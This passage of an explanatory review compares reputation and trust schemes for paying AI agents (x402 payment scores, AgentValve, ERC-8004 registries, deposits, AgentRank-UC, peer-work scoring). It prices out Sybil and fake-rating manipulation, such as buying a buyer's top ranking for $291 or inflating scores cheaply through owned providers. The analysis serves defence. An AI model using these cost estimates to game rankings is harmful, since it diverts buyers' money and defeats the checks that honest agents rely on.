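The researchers collected data on 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. They calculated scores as of 21 June and checked whether each buyer's top-rated candidate was the next new provider that buyer paid. Only 813 buyers qualified for this test, because few buyers stayed active. Of the 136,646 that had paid someone in the previous 90 days, 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30, and most of those did not try a new provider that already had at least two customers.

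The table compares the three scores with an ordinary similarity rule, which counts how many co-users have paid a candidate and ignores the amounts.

| Score | Put the buyer's next choice first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of first place for the largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity rule | 23.2% | $358 | $1.86 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $289 |
| Summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $289 |
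| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $291 |

Buyers had 381 candidates on average, so picking at random would be right about 0.3% of the time. The amplified score was right for about three fewer of the 813 buyers than the similarity rule, and it would cost 23 times as much to manipulate. The flow score has the strictest guarantee but predicts poorly, because it gave several candidates the same score for 78% of buyers.

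The $8,259 is a fifth of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days, but a manipulator doesn't need to reach all of them. The largest buyer accounted for $12,612 of that total, and reaching first place for that buyer alone costs $291, or about 2.3% of its spending. A provider that delivers nothing would profit if it diverted more than $291 from that buyer.

The real cost may be even lower, because the manipulator gets services for the money it pays honest providers, which the calculation treats as lost. A principal that has to buy data anyway could buy it from the providers whose customers it wants to reach and get the score at no extra cost.

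### What a payment leaves out

A payment shows that someone bought a service, not that they were satisfied. In the data, 51% of buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them, and some of those buyers may have stayed away because they got nothing for their money. Their payments still raise the provider's score. The number of different days on which a buyer paid a provider predicted choices better than any score based on the amount paid, perhaps because satisfied customers come back. It ranked the provider chosen next in first place 25.5% of the time. The researchers left this version out of their main cost comparison because it makes a manipulator wait as well as pay, and they could not put a price on waiting.

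The proof also leaves out a provider that serves customers honestly for a while and then cheats, which is the case that worried Gatta and colleagues most. The proof assumes that no honest co-user has ever paid the manipulator's provider. Once some have paid it, their payments support the provider's score for up to 90 days, and payments from its first victims raise the score further.

Another assumption is that the manipulator owns none of the providers the buyer already pays. Suppose it owns the provider that received the buyer's $4 in the example above. Its false buyers can then pay both that provider and the candidate, and the manipulator loses only the fees. The flow score still can't exceed 4, but each false buyer adds 4 to each of the other two scores. At the 1.7-cent fee the researchers assume, a hundred false buyers would raise both scores to 400 for about $3.40. So the two scores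 that predict well are safe only from manipulators that have never sold the buyer anything.

Newcomers have no score. A new provider stays unrated until some co-user tries it, and faces a form of probation. A buyer that has never paid anyone has no known providers. The researchers suggest that new buyers begin with a curated list, but those buyers must then trust whoever compiles it.

Some of the payments may not be genuine. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that anyone can inflate the number of x402 payments almost for free, because the service that submits a payment covers the fee and nothing on the blockchain shows who controls that service. The Circle researchers removed self-payments, but a payment between two wallets with the same hidden owner looks like any other. So some of the choices that the scores predicted may not have been made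 by real customers.

Circle also has a commercial interest in ratings based on payments. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), Circle's USDC made up 98.8% of the dollar volume of x402 payments on Ethereum-compatible blockchains in mid-May 2026.

### Letting the customer report afterwards

*AgentValve* adds the missing report. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in dollars, to others. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust from buyer to seller can cover it. The system then sets aside trust equal to the payment until the buyer reports on the result. A good report frees that trust and adds the same amount of new trust in the seller. A bad report destroys the trust that was set aside. If the buyer doesn't report in time, the system frees the trust and adds none.

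Under these rules, a manipulator's identities together can never take more than the trust that honest agents have extended to them. An agent that starts cheating after serving honestly can steal roughly as much as it has honestly sold, plus whatever trust it bought on entry. A malicious buyer can also destroy trust between honest agents by filing false complaints, but only up to a fixed multiple of what it has paid honest agents. In simulations with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, losses stayed within the limit.

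This protection burdens honest users. New sellers pay a non-refundable fee equal to the trust they receive, and someone has to choose the trusted agents from which the first chains start. Each payment costs between 4 and 21 cents to process. The median x402 payment in Circle's data was 1 cent, so checking a typical purchase would cost several times as much as the purchase itself.

### Repairs to the registries

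Xiong and colleagues recommend simpler changes to the ERC-8004 registries, where moving a typical agent's score costs between a fraction of a cent and about 5 cents, depending on the blockchain. The easiest is to fix a scale for each kind of rating and reject numbers outside it. This costs honest raters nothing and would stop one huge rating from determining an agent's score.

Another way to make ratings costlier to fake is to replace the average with the median, because a manipulator must supply about half of all the ratings to set the median at will. This helps popular agents more than the typical agent, which has only a few ratings. Even an agent with 100 honest ratings below 90 would need only about 100 false top ratings to pass that mark, which would cost a total of 27 cents on Base. The median can also hide a minority of bad experiences. An agent that cheats four customers in ten can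 have the same median as one that cheats nobody, so it has less reason to treat everyone well.

Xiong and colleagues would also limit how much any one reviewer can affect a score. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Because a reviewer can open more wallets, the limit would apply to each principal rather than each wallet. The registry would identify principals by a verified identity or by who first funded their wallets. The funding method is free for users, but it might count strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange as one reviewer.

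They also want each rating to refer to a payment or a completed task that others can verify. This would stop people from rating agents they have never dealt with. But a principal could still hire its own agent and get the money back, and free services would be harder to rate. A proof of payment is costly to fake only if the principal loses the money, so *Anduin* gives no credit for payments between a manipulator's own wallets.

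### Deposits, tests and verified identities

A deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats makes new names costly without revealing who owns them. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the deposit has to grow with the amount of business an agent handles, because a better reputation can increase the amount the agent could steal faster than it increases the future income it would lose by cheating.

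Suppose an agent handles $100 of customers' money at a time, could steal all of it, and earns a 5% fee. Locking up a deposit costs it 1% of the deposit over the same period. With a deposit of *D* dollars, and leaving future business aside, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

$$5-0.01D \;\ge\; 100-D$$

which works out to a deposit of about $96. Locking up that much costs an honest agent almost a fifth of its fee. The prospect of future business reduces the deposit needed, but the deposit also makes honest business less profitable, so the agent has less to lose by cheating and may have less reason to provide good service. Someone also has to decide when an agent has cheated.

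Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, object that deposits favour the wealthy and tie up money. In their company's network, AI models answer questions and rank each other's answers. A new participant joins by passing tests in subjects of its choice, such as mathematics or programming, and a principal with a hundred names has to pass them a hundred times. As with the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers' effort is not wasted, because the network can use good test answers. A participant whose reputation falls too low has to take the tests again.

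A principal with one capable model can still pass the tests under every name it uses if it is willing to pay for the computing. The tests also measure whether an agent is able to contribute, not whether it will, and free-riders in a public goods game are usually able to contribute.

If every agent's name can be traced to a principal that others can verify, as Reid and colleagues suggest, a bad record follows the principal to its next agent, and newcomers no longer have to serve probation because others shed bad records by changing names. But honest users have to give up some privacy and depend on whoever issues the credentials, and people who can't get a credential are shut out. *Anduin* adds that a credential shows who is behind a service but not whether the service is good. Identity checks therefore make it harder for one principal to submit many ratings under different names, but ratings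 are still needed to judge quality.

### Ranking agents by reported competence

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking called AgentRank-UC, which combines how often other agents use an agent with how well it performs. Every hour or day, each agent sends a signed summary of its dealings with each provider: how many requests it made, how many succeeded, and how good, fast, cheap and safe the results were. A central index turns these summaries into two networks, one of usage and one of competence, and calculates a PageRank-like score on each. The final score for an agent is proportional to

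$$\text{usage}^{\,p}\times\text{competence}^{\,1-p}$$

where *p*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Unless *p* is close to 0 or 1, popular but poor agents score badly, and so do good ones that nobody uses.

Newcomers do better here than under *Anduin*, because the formula shares out part of both scores among all names, whether or not anyone has used them. But when names are free to register, a principal can collect more of that part by registering more names. Suppose 85% of the usage score follows requests and the rest is split equally among all names. Under the limit that Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove, a principal with a tenth of all names could get at most 86.5% of the usage score. If it registers enough new names to hold nine-tenths, the limit rises to 98.5%. They suggest giving verified agents a larger starting share and letting the influence of new names grow slowly, which brings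 back identity checks or probation.

The limit on the combined score assumes that false names can't raise the competence score. But someone who uses false names to invent requests can just as easily invent good results. Signatures don't prevent this, because they prove only who sent a report. The proposed defence is to audit 1 to 5% of the records, partly by comparing the caller's count with the provider's, but that comparison is useless when one principal runs both the caller and the provider. Auditors could also require evidence from secure hardware, which would place some burden on honest users.

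In simulations with 100 agents, AgentRank-UC gave a group of colluding agents much less weight than a ranking based on usage alone did. The colluders called each other constantly but reported their mediocre results truthfully, so the simulations did not test false reports of competence.

### Peers who work for each other

Of these cases, the one Stannat and colleagues studied is the closest to a shared resource. Peers work for each other without payment, for example by passing on files. When several peers ask an agent for help, it uses their scores to decide whom to serve. A simple score is the work a peer has done for others minus the work it has received. A free-rider can inflate that score by inventing peers that claim it has worked for them.

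Stannat and colleagues compare the total work a principal's names receive from honest peers with the total work the names do for those peers. They consider a scoring rule safe if the ratio of work received to work done stays below some finite limit as the principal adds names. Under such a rule, the principal cannot receive unlimited work without also doing unlimited work.

They prove that a rule is safe in this sense, as measured by scores, if it meets several conditions. One is that a name can earn a score only if a chain of work connects it to the agent doing the scoring. Another is that if a principal attaches many false names to one that has done real work, the false names' combined scores must not exceed what one of them would have earned alone. In a chain of names that each vouch for the next, the scores must also add up to a finite total however long the chain grows.

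A finite limit on how much work a principal can take for each hour it gives is still a weak guarantee for sustaining contribution. A rule that lets a principal take ten hours of work for every hour it gives counts as safe, because ten is finite. The network may survive that, but the principal gets ten times as much for its work as it would under a one-for-one rule, so it has a strong reason to keep its false names. To remove that reason, the ratio must be no higher than an honest peer could expect.

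Limiting scores also doesn't necessarily limit how much work a principal can get by using them. The scores in a personalised version of PageRank never total more than 1, so false names can't inflate them without limit. Yet Stannat and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a principal can get unlimited work from honest peers by using as few as two names that report heavy work for each other.

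Honest peers lose some credit because of this protection. Suppose ten newcomers each start by working for the same established peer. Because they look just like ten false names, a rule that meets the conditions can't give all ten together more credit than it would give one of them. They can earn more only by working for other peers, who must be willing to accept help from strangers.

### When nobody receives the contribution

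Most of these repairs require a specific recipient who can confirm the contribution, such as a provider who receives a payment or a peer who receives another peer's work. A token put in a common pot benefits everyone a little, so no single recipient can rate the contributor or issue a receipt.

If agents pay into the pot, whoever runs it can log what each name puts in. A principal that splits 20 tokens among ten names then gets ten records of small contributions instead of ten good ones. But a principal that fills all four places in the four-player game puts in 80 tokens and gets 128 back, so all its names earn a perfect record at a profit. A contribution should therefore count only to the extent that it benefited agents outside the principal's control.

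One step in *Anduin* could be adapted for this. It measures the link between two buyers as the smaller of the amounts they have paid to a provider they share. If a common pot replaced the provider, an agent would trust another only up to the smaller of their two contributions to the pot. A manipulator could then earn a score only by contributing to a pot that the agent judging it also contributes to, which the group wants it to do anyway. The score could still mislead if the principal held three of the four places, because it would then get back at least what it contributed, and it might stop contributing once it held only one place. No one seems to have tested such a scheme with language-model agents.

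Contributing by taking less is harder to record. With a fishery or a shared service credit, a log shows what each name has taken, and a new name has taken nothing. A principal that overuses the resource through ten names can look moderate under each. Verified identity helps because it lets the operator add up everything a principal takes, while medians, proofs of payment and competence tests don't help. Deposits can also help if each agent's allowance is proportional to its deposit, since splitting the deposit among ten names also splits the allowance. But rich principals would then be entitled to more of the resource than poor ones.

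Ratings are still needed when contributions differ in quality. A log can show that an agent added a thousand records to a shared dataset, but someone has to examine the records to judge their quality. Agents are tempted to leave this reporting to others, so Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose placing regular reporters slightly higher in the rankings. That could work in a market, where a higher rank brings in customers. In a common pool, the reward would have to be something members value, such as a larger allowance or first choice of partners.
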